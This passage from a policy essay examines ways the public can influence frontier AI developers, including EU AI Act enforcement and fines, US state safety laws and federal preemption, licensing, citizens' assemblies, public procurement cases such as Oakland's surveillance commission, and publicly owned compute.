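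The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on models through its AI Office. It can demand documents and then test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the testers may ask for the source code, the model's weights and any access that the provider's own employees have. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to then request that the provider comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows it to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

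The July regulation also allows interim measures. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This may be the Commission's strongest power, but a company could challenge it by arguing that blocking a product goes beyond the procedural details the Act authorised the Commission to fill in.

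All these market powers apply only within the EU, so a developer that withdraws a model from there can keep training it, selling it and using it in its own laboratories elsewhere.

Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned the security and testing of models, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Several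 campaign groups and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

#### Where the public comes in

Members of the public have no formal way to complain that a model breaks these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* covers AI systems but excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. Only businesses that build products on a model can complain about these breaches, through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Employees and others who work with a provider can use a separate whistleblower channel.

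The Act also created an Advisory Forum, which ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) calls the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society. Of its 174 members, 36 represent non-profits. Selection ended nine months after applications closed, so the Forum missed the debates on several important guidelines. Members are chosen for their expertise or affiliation, not by lot or election, and can only advise. A separate Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts has a little more influence, because the Act lets it send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model.

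### How much would a fine hurt?

The Commission had not announced a fine against a model provider under the AI Act by early December 2026, so the best guide to its behaviour is how it enforces the Digital Services Act. In July it fined the Chinese online marketplace AliExpress €550 million under that law for doing too little to stop the sale of illegal products, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

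A fine the size of AliExpress's, somewhat more than $600 million, is about the largest the AI Act would allow the Commission to impose on OpenAI. In *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), Sherwood News reported the company's annualised revenue, meaning its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12. Its actual turnover in 2025 was lower, because revenue grew during the year. But even on the full $20 billion, the Act's ceiling of 3% of turnover would be $600 million.

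By August 2026, The Business Times was reporting that OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $40 billion, or about $110 million a day. Suppose that holding back a new model would cost the company a tenth of its revenue, about $11 million a day. Under the compliance condition, a $600 million fine it was sure to pay would make it accept a delay of up to about 55 days. If it saw only a 50% chance of paying, the expected penalty would be $300 million, and it would accept at most about 27 days. It would accept a longer delay only if defiance also brought large enough other losses, such as lost customers or investors.

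The same calculation for other rules shows how small the American penalties are. The table uses a company that earned $20 billion last year and now earns at a rate of $40 billion a year.

| Rule | Largest penalty | How long the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 39 minutes |
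| EU AI Act | 3% of last year's turnover | 5.5 days |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of last year's turnover | 11 days |

A company could commit many violations, so the totals could be higher. The Digital Services Act mainly concerns illegal content and the safety of children, but it now applies to ChatGPT, which has until the end of December to comply.

Losing the European market would cost the company far more than any of these fines. If Europe supplied a quarter of its revenue, exclusion would cost $10 billion a year, compared with $4 billion for a year's delay. Enforcement is weaker if a company refuses to withdraw its model, because the Act's stated penalty for ignoring that request is another fine. However, a company that openly sold a banned model would probably lose business customers and cloud partners, who would face legal trouble themselves.

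### What American states have done

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to a state office and protect employees who raise concerns. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, which gives them a small formal role. SB 53 does not allow the state to block a release.

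New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles it. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois legislators have taken up their own frontier AI bill, SB 315.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditors. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the state from 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organisations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws do not require any developer to have an audit, but an audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm. Days later, Newsom signed an executive order that brings some deadlines forward by about a year. In it, he also asks an expert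 group how to strengthen the state's safety laws, and raises the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies and of a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

OpenAI supported both auditing bills (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026) and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in 2025. Supporters take the companies' backing as evidence that safety rules are workable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the industry cannot "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the bills because they would add Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing.

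A more sceptical reading is that the companies backed rules that required almost no change from them. SB 53 largely requires disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic were already making, and the auditing laws offer a legal benefit for being audited without requiring audits. Their support therefore doesn't show how they would respond to a rule that could stop a release. It still has some value, because the reporting duties also apply to less careful developers, and any later law that made audits compulsory would need qualified auditors.

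### Licences

Under a licensing system, a developer may not train or release a model above some threshold until a regulator gives permission. Governments already license medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors this way. Policymakers and companies have proposed versions for AI since 2023:

- In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take a licence away. Microsoft proposed licences both for such models and for the data centres that run them.
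- In July 2023, a group of academics and AI company staff led by Markus Anderljung considered licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*, alongside safety standards and supervision.
- In September 2023, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body. Two years later they introduced a bill that would make developers put advanced models through a government testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day.
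- In May 2026, the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, compared the idea to the approval of medicines.

Congress has enacted none of these. China comes closer to licensing, because companies there must pass a security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the public. But officials decide which chatbots pass, so a licence can give a state a lot of leverage without giving the public any.

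#### Why the threshold counts computing operations

A regulator has to decide who needs a licence before anyone knows what a model can do. Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it in advance and large amounts are hard to hide. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. In practice it might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. Reaching 10^26 operations would then take

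10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

A training run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 2.9 million days, or 30,000 chips about 96 days. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take a tenth as long.

Compute is becoming a worse measure of a model's ability, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less of it and a small model can learn by copying the answers of a large one. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how a model is used. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024 partly because it applied to large models whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings. A law can address some of these problems by letting a regulator revise the threshold, as the AI Act does, or add particular models to those it covers.

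#### The case for licences and the objections

A fine comes after the harm, and some harms can't be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no government can recall them. A licence shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to show that its safeguards work before it earns anything from the model. The regulator can withhold everything the developer stands to gain from the model, like the electricity supplier in the earlier example.

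One objection is that the regulator could be captured and come to serve the industry it oversees. Only a few companies understand frontier models well, so an agency would hire from them and rely on their data. Altman's early enthusiasm for licensing made critics suspect that OpenAI wanted rules it could help to write. This risk applies to every kind of AI regulation that needs expertise, and under licensing even a captured regulator would at least have to put its name to each approval.

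Critics also fear that licences would protect established companies from competition. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 96-day training run above would cost about $138 million. A $5 million application would add less than 4%, which would hardly deter a company able to train such a model. Delay is a more serious problem, because a start-up with one product and a year's cash can't wait as long as Google can. A low threshold would make the burden worse by also requiring licences from universities and developers who give their models away.

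I find the objection that licensing is too slow harder to answer. American regulators aim to decide on a standard new medicine in about ten months, and frontier companies often replace their models sooner than that. A government could instead license developers and inspect them regularly, as aviation authorities do with airlines. That would be faster, but it would weaken the main advantage of a licence because the regulator would no longer examine each model before release.

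Licences also give governments a way to punish companies. An administration could delay a company's licence because it disliked the company's politics or its chatbot's answers, and the company would find it hard to complain while waiting for approval.

### Where a public panel could enter

Existing licensing systems let outsiders take part. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must offer a hearing to anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect, which generally includes people who live nearby. Challengers must raise specific objections and usually pay for their own lawyers and experts, and they seldom stop a licence. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island got its full operating licence in 1989 despite years of opposition, but it never went into commercial service. Opponents got their leverage from the county and the state, which had refused to take part in the evacuation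 plan, rather than from the hearings. The owner agreed to close the plant in return for higher electricity rates.

State commissions that set electricity prices do more to help people take part. Most states fund an official consumer advocate, who can question the utility's witnesses. California also makes utilities pay the costs of groups whose evidence contributes substantially to a decision. An AI regulator would need similar support for participants, since few residents' groups could afford an expert on model testing.

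A citizens' assembly could usefully decide the conditions that apply to all licences, such as how much risk is tolerable, which harms a developer must test for and how much notice the public should get. It would be poorly suited to judging individual models, because the evidence would be technical and partly secret and the members would have to meet for every release. A law could make the assembly's conditions take effect unless the regulator rejected them and published reasons that a court could examine. This would put the regulator at L2 on the Democracy Levels. A developer that ignored conditions in force would lose its permission to sell.

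In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues for giving the public this kind of role. He says technical standards move political choices to small groups of experts, and ordinary accountability rules rarely let people question whether AI should be used at all in areas such as child protection. He sees citizens' assemblies as one remedy, and notes that they often get their legitimacy from a legal mandate. They also need competing experts, since a single set of experts could steer the result.

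Europe could try a smaller version without new legislation. When the Commission is considering action over a serious risk, the provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them legally binding. A company could offer to follow an assembly's decision on, for example, the tests a model must pass before release. If it broke the promise, the Commission could reopen the case and fine it. The company could not rewrite the commitment on its own, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its scaling policy when circumstances changed. But the company would have to volunteer, and it would probably do so only to avoid something worse.

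### What officials did when they asked

Governments have already asked the public about AI rules, and the results show that inviting comment achieves little by itself. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. They counted who answered, checked what background information people had, and searched official documents for evidence that the answers changed anything.

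| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Models with openly published weights | National AI roadmap |
| Time open | About nine weeks in 2023 | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Roughly one response per | 50,000 people | 1 million people | 700,000 people |

Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and published the final version six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had used the comments, but they found that the final version had the same structure and content as the draft. The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, which few people could answer in full. Its report mentioned the consultation but didn't show what difference it had made.

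Australia did best of the three governments, though Aaronson and Moreno did not class any of them as responsive. It held meetings, invited written comments, and published a response linking people's concerns to planned measures. One result was a temporary expert group that worked on designing safeguards until September 2024. The government proposed mandatory safeguards that month, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

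That judgement may be slightly harsh on the Americans. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and the agency's report advised against restricting them for now. The comments may have influenced the report, or officials may already have held that view. Outsiders can't tell which because the agency didn't explain itself, and this supports the case for requiring reasons.

None of these exercises used a random sample or gave people time to discuss the subject, so they don't show how officials would treat a citizens' assembly. But their weakness lay partly in what officials were required to do afterwards, which better participants would not have changed.

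### Laws made by voters

In some American states, voters can pass binding laws without the legislature's approval. Californians adopted a landmark privacy law by ballot initiative in 2020 (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). In recent years, campaigners in California have needed about 547,000 valid signatures to put a new statute on the ballot. If a majority approves it, the legislature generally cannot repeal it without another public vote, unless the measure allows this. A deliberation tool could help campaigners find wording that most voters would accept.

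Companies can also use ballot measures. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent around $200 million on a California measure that let them keep treating drivers as independent contractors. About 59% of voters approved it.

### Who gets to regulate?

The federal government can override state laws by taking away states' power to regulate a matter, which is called preemption. The AI industry's allies in Washington have tried several times to do this for AI. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from a budget bill. Republican leaders then tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill, according to Kleinman in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*.

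In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome, which would need Democratic votes in the Senate, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

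Legal pressure can lead a state to weaken its AI law without a court ruling, even if, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues, neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any judge had decided the case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

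Supporters of preemption say companies can't follow 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on its own assumptions about faster AI adoption.

A better argument for national rules is that they could be stronger. A draft bill of June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to admit licensed auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Each breach could have cost up to $1 million a day. No American state law combined such audits and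 penalties. However, the audits would have expired along with the freeze after three years, and in the meantime state voters could not have added rules on how companies build models.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and would bar states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan published a new outline that would let stricter state laws survive (floor preemption), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not accepted the changes.

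The election makes a broad ban on state laws unlikely for now, but it doesn't guarantee a strong federal law. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the 60 that most bills need in practice and the 67 needed to override a presidential veto. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster. Democrats won six more governorships, and many of their candidates had made promises on data centres or digital surveillance.

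### Political money

AI companies and investors have spent heavily on the elections that decide these questions. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

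Such spending can be rational even if it rarely works. The rule that would cost a company $4 billion in delay is an example. If $100 million of political spending lowers the rule's chance of passing by three percentage points, the company saves an expected 0.03 × $4 billion = $120 million. Each supporter of the rule would gain only a little from it, so none has a comparable reason to spend.

Money didn't decide everything in 2026. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the computer industry's association had asked him to veto it. These cases suggest that companies are most likely to lose when an issue is visible enough for voters to punish politicians over it. Technical details such as audit rules and the definition of a "developer" are seldom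 that visible.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". He later chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

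The accord covers more of the leading companies than any single firm's pledge, which reduces their fear of losing ground to a more careless rival. But a company can leave, and the public had no part in writing the terms.

Consumer protection law may offer an indirect route. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and since the late 1990s it has used this power against firms that broke their published privacy promises. It could try the same with a company that falsely told customers it followed the accord. That would depend on the commission's willingness to act, and in July it voted to seek comment on a statement that federal policy could override state laws like Colorado's. A state attorney general could bring a similar case under state consumer law without federal approval.

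## What can public buyers demand?

A government that can't regulate an AI company may still be its customer, and its officials can refuse to sign a contract until the company accepts certain terms. In the United States, states may keep this power even if Washington succeeds in overriding their AI laws. Executive Order 14365 told the president's advisers to exempt states' own purchases of AI from the federal law they were to propose. Federal law can still limit this power, though. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders who did business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions.

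### How consent becomes a condition of a contract

An ordinance can forbid officials to buy a certain kind of system until the public has had a chance to comment. The department that wants the system first publishes a policy on how it would be used. A body of residents examines the policy, and the elected council votes. If the council approves, the city writes the policy's limits into the contract, so that it can withhold the remaining payments from a vendor who breaks them.

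The ordinance binds the officials and affects the vendor only through them. But American courts often refuse to enforce a contract that an official had no authority to sign, so a vendor that goes ahead without the vote risks not being paid for its work.

### Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland

Pandey and Saxena's 22 documents cover three places whose rules differed greatly in strength.

| | Allegheny County | Detroit | Oakland |
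|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Risk scores in child welfare | Facial recognition | Surveillance technology in general |
| Public step before purchase | None required, though the county held meetings | None in 2017; a hearing and council vote since 2021 | A citizen commission's recommendation, then a council vote |
| Who can refuse | The county | The council, except in emergencies | The council |
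| Main weakness | The county reports on its own engagement | The police define an emergency | The commission only advises, and relies on the police for information |

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool scores a family's risk when someone reports suspected child maltreatment to a hotline. The county bought it through a competitive process and commissioned an outside ethical review and two evaluations. The county says in its summary that it "sought input from the community", including at six meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena checked who the "external stakeholders" were and found agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists the families whose records are used to calculate the scores as participants. Some parents may have attended, but no one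 outside the county could have withheld consent.

The purchase also determined early on what people could discuss. Presenters assured attendees that the tool used only data the county already held. The documents never treat it as an open question whether poverty should count as a sign of risk to a child.

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or council approval. Opponents therefore had to fight a system that was already running, and in September 2020 the council voted to extend the contract. The following year it passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. The police can avoid this in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves and the council approves in closed session. Tawana Petty, who had campaigned against the system for years, warned that repeated extensions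 could negate the policy. (Pandey and Saxena's introduction attributes this clause to Oakland, but their analysis and Petty's remarks concern Detroit.)

Some exception is reasonable, because police searching for a kidnapped child can't wait for a hearing. The council could have defined an emergency in the ordinance itself and made any permission lapse after, say, 30 days unless it voted in public to renew the permission.

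Oakland's rule is the strongest of the three. The council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a recommendation from the Privacy Advisory Commission, nine volunteers with relevant expertise. The council must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. Departments then report every year on each technology they use. According to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026), the commission can respond by recommending that a department stop using the technology or that the policy change.

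The "binding no" that Pandey and Saxena credit to Oakland belongs to the council, not the commission. The commission is at L1 on the Democracy Levels, since the council must hear its advice but may reject it.

### What went wrong in Oakland

The commission grew out of residents' protest against a surveillance hub that Oakland planned in 2013, which would have combined more than 700 cameras, facial recognition and other tools. The council confined the hub to the port and airport, and in 2016 it created the commission. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) describes some early successes. At the commission's second meeting, a police official explained in public for the first time how the department had been tracking people's phones since 2006. The council then adopted the commission's policy requiring a warrant. The council also ended a little-known agreement with the federal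 immigration agency after the commission investigated it.

In 2019 Brian Hofer, the commission's chair, began asking the police for records of how they used cameras that read number plates. They told him to file a public records request like anyone else, then never handed over everything. The records he did get showed that the police kept scans for two years, although their own policy said six months, and gave the FBI more access than the policy allowed. The police later admitted that they had done no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018.

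In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the cameras for two years. A council committee instead told the police to produce the documents, but the police produced only some of them. Hofer sued that September under the ordinance, which lets anyone take the city to court, but he had to do so as a private citizen and head of a nonprofit, Secure Justice.

The commission had no lawyer, investigator or dedicated staff. The one city official who supported it also had other jobs. Seattle had three full-time employees working on its surveillance ordinance. Oakland's privacy officer, Joe Devries, blamed missteps and misunderstandings and did not think the police were trying to thwart the commission. Hofer, who had advised other cities on setting up similar bodies, concluded, "I don't think it can work at all without an inspector general."

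The commission was supposed to raise *p*, the chance of enforcement in the compliance condition. Volunteers who depend on the police for evidence can't raise it much. But staff alone would not have solved the problem, because by 2021 the council knew about the missing audits and the overlong storage and still declined to impose the suspension.

Neighbouring Berkeley had a similar experience. Departing members of the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) wrote that they accepted a purely advisory role but were resigning because information was delayed and agreed policies were reversed. More than 84% of the city's voters had backed creating the board.

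Oakland's commission faced a bigger test in 2025, when the police proposed a $2.25 million, two-year contract with Flock Safety, a camera company. The contract covered 290 plate readers and 40 new cameras that can pan and zoom, and would have let the police connect privately owned cameras. The commission voted 4–2 against it in October. A council committee then split 2–2, but another committee sent the proposal to the full council, as Local News Matters reported. After hearing from 145 members of the public, the council approved it 7–1 on 16 December.

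The council had reasons for disagreeing. Police credited the existing cameras with 98 arrests and 29 recovered guns since July 2024, and many business owners wanted more cameras. Councillors also added safeguards against sharing data outside California and required five independent audits. The commission's objections probably helped produce these terms, although immigrant rights and privacy campaigners were making the same points.

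Eight months later the city still hadn't signed the contract, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). The council authorises contracts, but the city administrator signs them. A local reporter interviewed for the article knew of no confirmed explanation, though one theory was that officials were waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit. Secure Justice had sued again in November 2025, asking a court to stop the use of plate readers. It also alleged that the police had misled the council to avoid competitive bidding, according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025).

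The older cameras kept running, probably under an agreement with the state highway patrol. The police department's annual report recorded about 638 million number plate captures in 2025, or roughly 1,450 per resident. The public knows this because the ordinance requires the report. But the new cameras could not go up without a signature. A purchasing rule is much better at holding back a new product than at controlling one already in use.

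### Pausing a system after purchase

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger for use after the purchase. The ledger is a tamper-evident, machine-readable record that links what people said about an AI system to what its maintainers did in response.

Suppose a city uses an image generator to show residents how a waterfront might look. Workshop participants notice that the pictures lack continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. A steward, usually a community organisation authorised to act for participants, records the complaint, the terms on which others may reuse it and what the participants were paid. The maintainers change the system and link the change to the complaint. They also create a test from a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide written by the participants, and run it on the new version.

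Months later an update fails the same test. The steward can then issue a Capability Voucher, which pauses image generation until the maintainers fix the fault and the system passes again. The people who wrote the test can earn credits, which the city may convert into payment.

The voucher works only inside what Mushkani calls the adoption boundary, meaning the systems and contracts the buyer controls. The city can switch off the generator in its own consultations, but the developer can keep selling the same model to everyone else. Even inside the boundary, the steward's power depends on the city building the voucher into its release controls and honouring it when a pause is inconvenient.

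Mushkani's model contract clause doesn't require suppliers to obey vouchers. The supplier must deliver a copy of the ledger with every release, and failing to do so is a material breach. But it only has to document which vouchers are active and whether anyone is enforcing them, so a supplier could report that it had ignored a voucher and still comply. A city that wanted vouchers to be binding would have to add a duty to obey them and put its own promise to respect them in an ordinance, as Oakland did with its council vote.

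The evidence for the ledger is thin so far. Mushkani wrote a data format and checked that sample entries fitted it. He also compared the public documents of four participatory urban planning projects with the ledger's requirements. Only one stated participants' payment terms, and none fully recorded how particular contributions led to particular changes. Mushkani worked on at least three of the four projects, so a hostile reading is unlikely to explain the gaps. No public agency has run the ledger in a live system. He has planned interviews with purchasing officials, community stewards and engineers but has not reported any. He also warns that maintainers could leave out awkward contributions, that people could submit poor tests to earn credits, and that the record could expose participants to surveillance.

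### Would a frontier developer care?

Oakland's contract would have been worth about $1.1 million a year to Flock. Cities spend much less on the most capable AI models. By mid-2025 San José had bought 89 ChatGPT licences for a little over $35,000, which OpenAI earns in about 28 seconds at the revenue reported in August 2026. In July 2025 the US defence department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even $200 million is less than two days of OpenAI's revenue.

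Cities also often have no contract with the developer. They buy a model through a cloud company, or as part of software for handling permits or complaints. Their contract terms then bind the seller, which may have little influence over the developer.

Governments are worth more to these companies than the revenue they bring in. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to American federal agencies for $1. They presumably expected later sales, and perhaps goodwill among officials who regulate them. A public refusal by a well-known city could therefore hurt a company more than losing the contract's revenue, but nobody has measured this.

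Public buyers would have more bargaining power if they acted together. San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and hundreds of public agencies have since joined. It publishes standard contract terms and an "AI FactSheet", where vendors describe a system's training data, performance and known limits. The coalition mainly standardises what its members ask for. It doesn't pool their orders, and each agency can still accept weaker terms.

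Public buyers have more leverage when they demand the same terms, because changing software is mostly a one-off cost. Suppose a vendor would have to spend $5 million to rebuild its product so that no outside agency can search a city's data. It would turn down one city that brings in $400,000 of profit. If 20 such cities made the same demand, the vendor would risk losing $8 million of profit and would do better to agree.

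By the same calculation, this is far from working on a frontier developer. At $400 each, licences for the roughly 20 million employees of American state and local governments would bring in $8 billion a year, a fifth of OpenAI's reported revenue. Even if only half of that were profit, losing it for more than a year would cost more than the $4 billion delay in the earlier example. But the United States has about 90,000 local governments, and nearly all of them would have to buy licences for all their staff and then be willing to give them up. Buyers would have a better chance if one good rival accepted their terms, since staff could switch without losing the tool.

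#### When vendors gave way

Public buyers have had their clearest successes when they could point to a law. In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry, which negotiates software contracts for about 300,000 government workstations, commissioned a privacy assessment of Microsoft Office. The assessment found that Office was collecting data about its users in breach of European privacy law. Microsoft agreed new contract terms with the ministry, and in November 2019 it announced similar terms for business customers worldwide.

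Flock also disabled its national search feature for all California agencies in 2025, a spokesperson said in KTVU's *Debate grows over Flock license plate cameras in Alameda County*. State law already barred those agencies from sharing plate data outside California, so buyers' demands don't fully explain the change. By that November, only eight cities across the country had paused or cancelled their contracts since the summer, while Flock had signed 800 contracts that year, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025).

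The Berkeley Police Accountability Board reports that police in Mountain View, California, found that Flock had silently turned on nationwide access, and had enabled statewide search on 29 of the city's 30 cameras. More than 250 agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches. Hofer and Flock's supporters both said that the city had opted in, apparently by mistake. The police chief shut the cameras down on 2 February 2026, and the council ended the contract three weeks later. The city could leave without a regulator proving a breach, but the unwanted access had lasted for more than a year before anyone noticed, so buyers need a right to inspect the settings as well as promises about data.

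By October 2026, other Bay Area cities were tightening or ending their contracts with Flock, while San Francisco's leaders defended theirs, which comes up for renewal in February 2027 (KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026)). Flock depends on local governments in a way that OpenAI and Google do not, so its concessions are a poor guide to what those companies would concede. National governments buy more, and some have used contracts to pressure AI companies, but for their own purposes.

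### Publicly owned compute

A government can buy frontier compute instead of trying to influence its owners. If the public owns the chips, no fine or boycott is needed to enforce a public decision, because the operator schedules the approved work. Three programmes show how much compute this could cover and who would make the decisions.

The European Union and its partner countries build shared supercomputers through EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost about €500 million. It draws about 16 megawatts, roughly a sixtieth of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. By the method used earlier for 30,000 chips, JUPITER would need about 120 days to reach 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. It could therefore train a model that counts as frontier under that law, but the climate scientists and physicists who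 use it would have no access during those four months.

The EU also plans up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It expects private investors to provide much of the money, so the public's control will depend on what the EU can negotiate with them.

The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give academics access to computing power and data. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies donated much of what it provides. In 2023, a government task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend in 2026 works out to $2.6 billion about every 31 hours.

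California's version, CalCompute, is mainly a plan. SB 53 provides for a consortium to design a public cluster and report to the legislature by January 2027, but only if legislators fund the work.

The programmes differ in who decides:

- EuroHPC's governing board, made up of the European Commission and the participating countries, sets the rules on access. Experts judge the applications.
- The National Science Foundation and its partners choose which American research projects get time, within the limits of what companies donate.
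- CalCompute's consortium would include labour organisations and public interest advocates as well as academics and AI experts, with state officials and legislative leaders appointing the members.

CalCompute comes closest to giving the public a seat, but appointed advocates are not a sample of the public, and the consortium's job is to recommend a design. None of the three uses a citizens' assembly. One could easily be added, for example to decide every two years how to divide the machine's hours between medicine, safety research, local languages and small companies. The operator could carry out the decision without anyone else's consent, so the process could start at L3. The assembly would still govern a very small share of the world's AI compute, and the publicly owned machine would run on chips designed by Nvidia.

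Public clusters may help less directly. Outside researchers can use them to test openly published models, and start-ups can train on them without depending on a cloud company that is also a competitor. A government could also make safety testing a condition of access. That condition would apply to developers who need free computing time, but the largest companies don't need it.

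## What can workers and creators win by bargaining?

Public buyers can withhold money, workers can withhold labour, and writers, musicians and website owners can sometimes withhold the material that AI models learn from. AI developers still need both the labour and the material, and several groups have used that need to win terms that a court or an arbitrator will enforce.

### Technology agreements before AI

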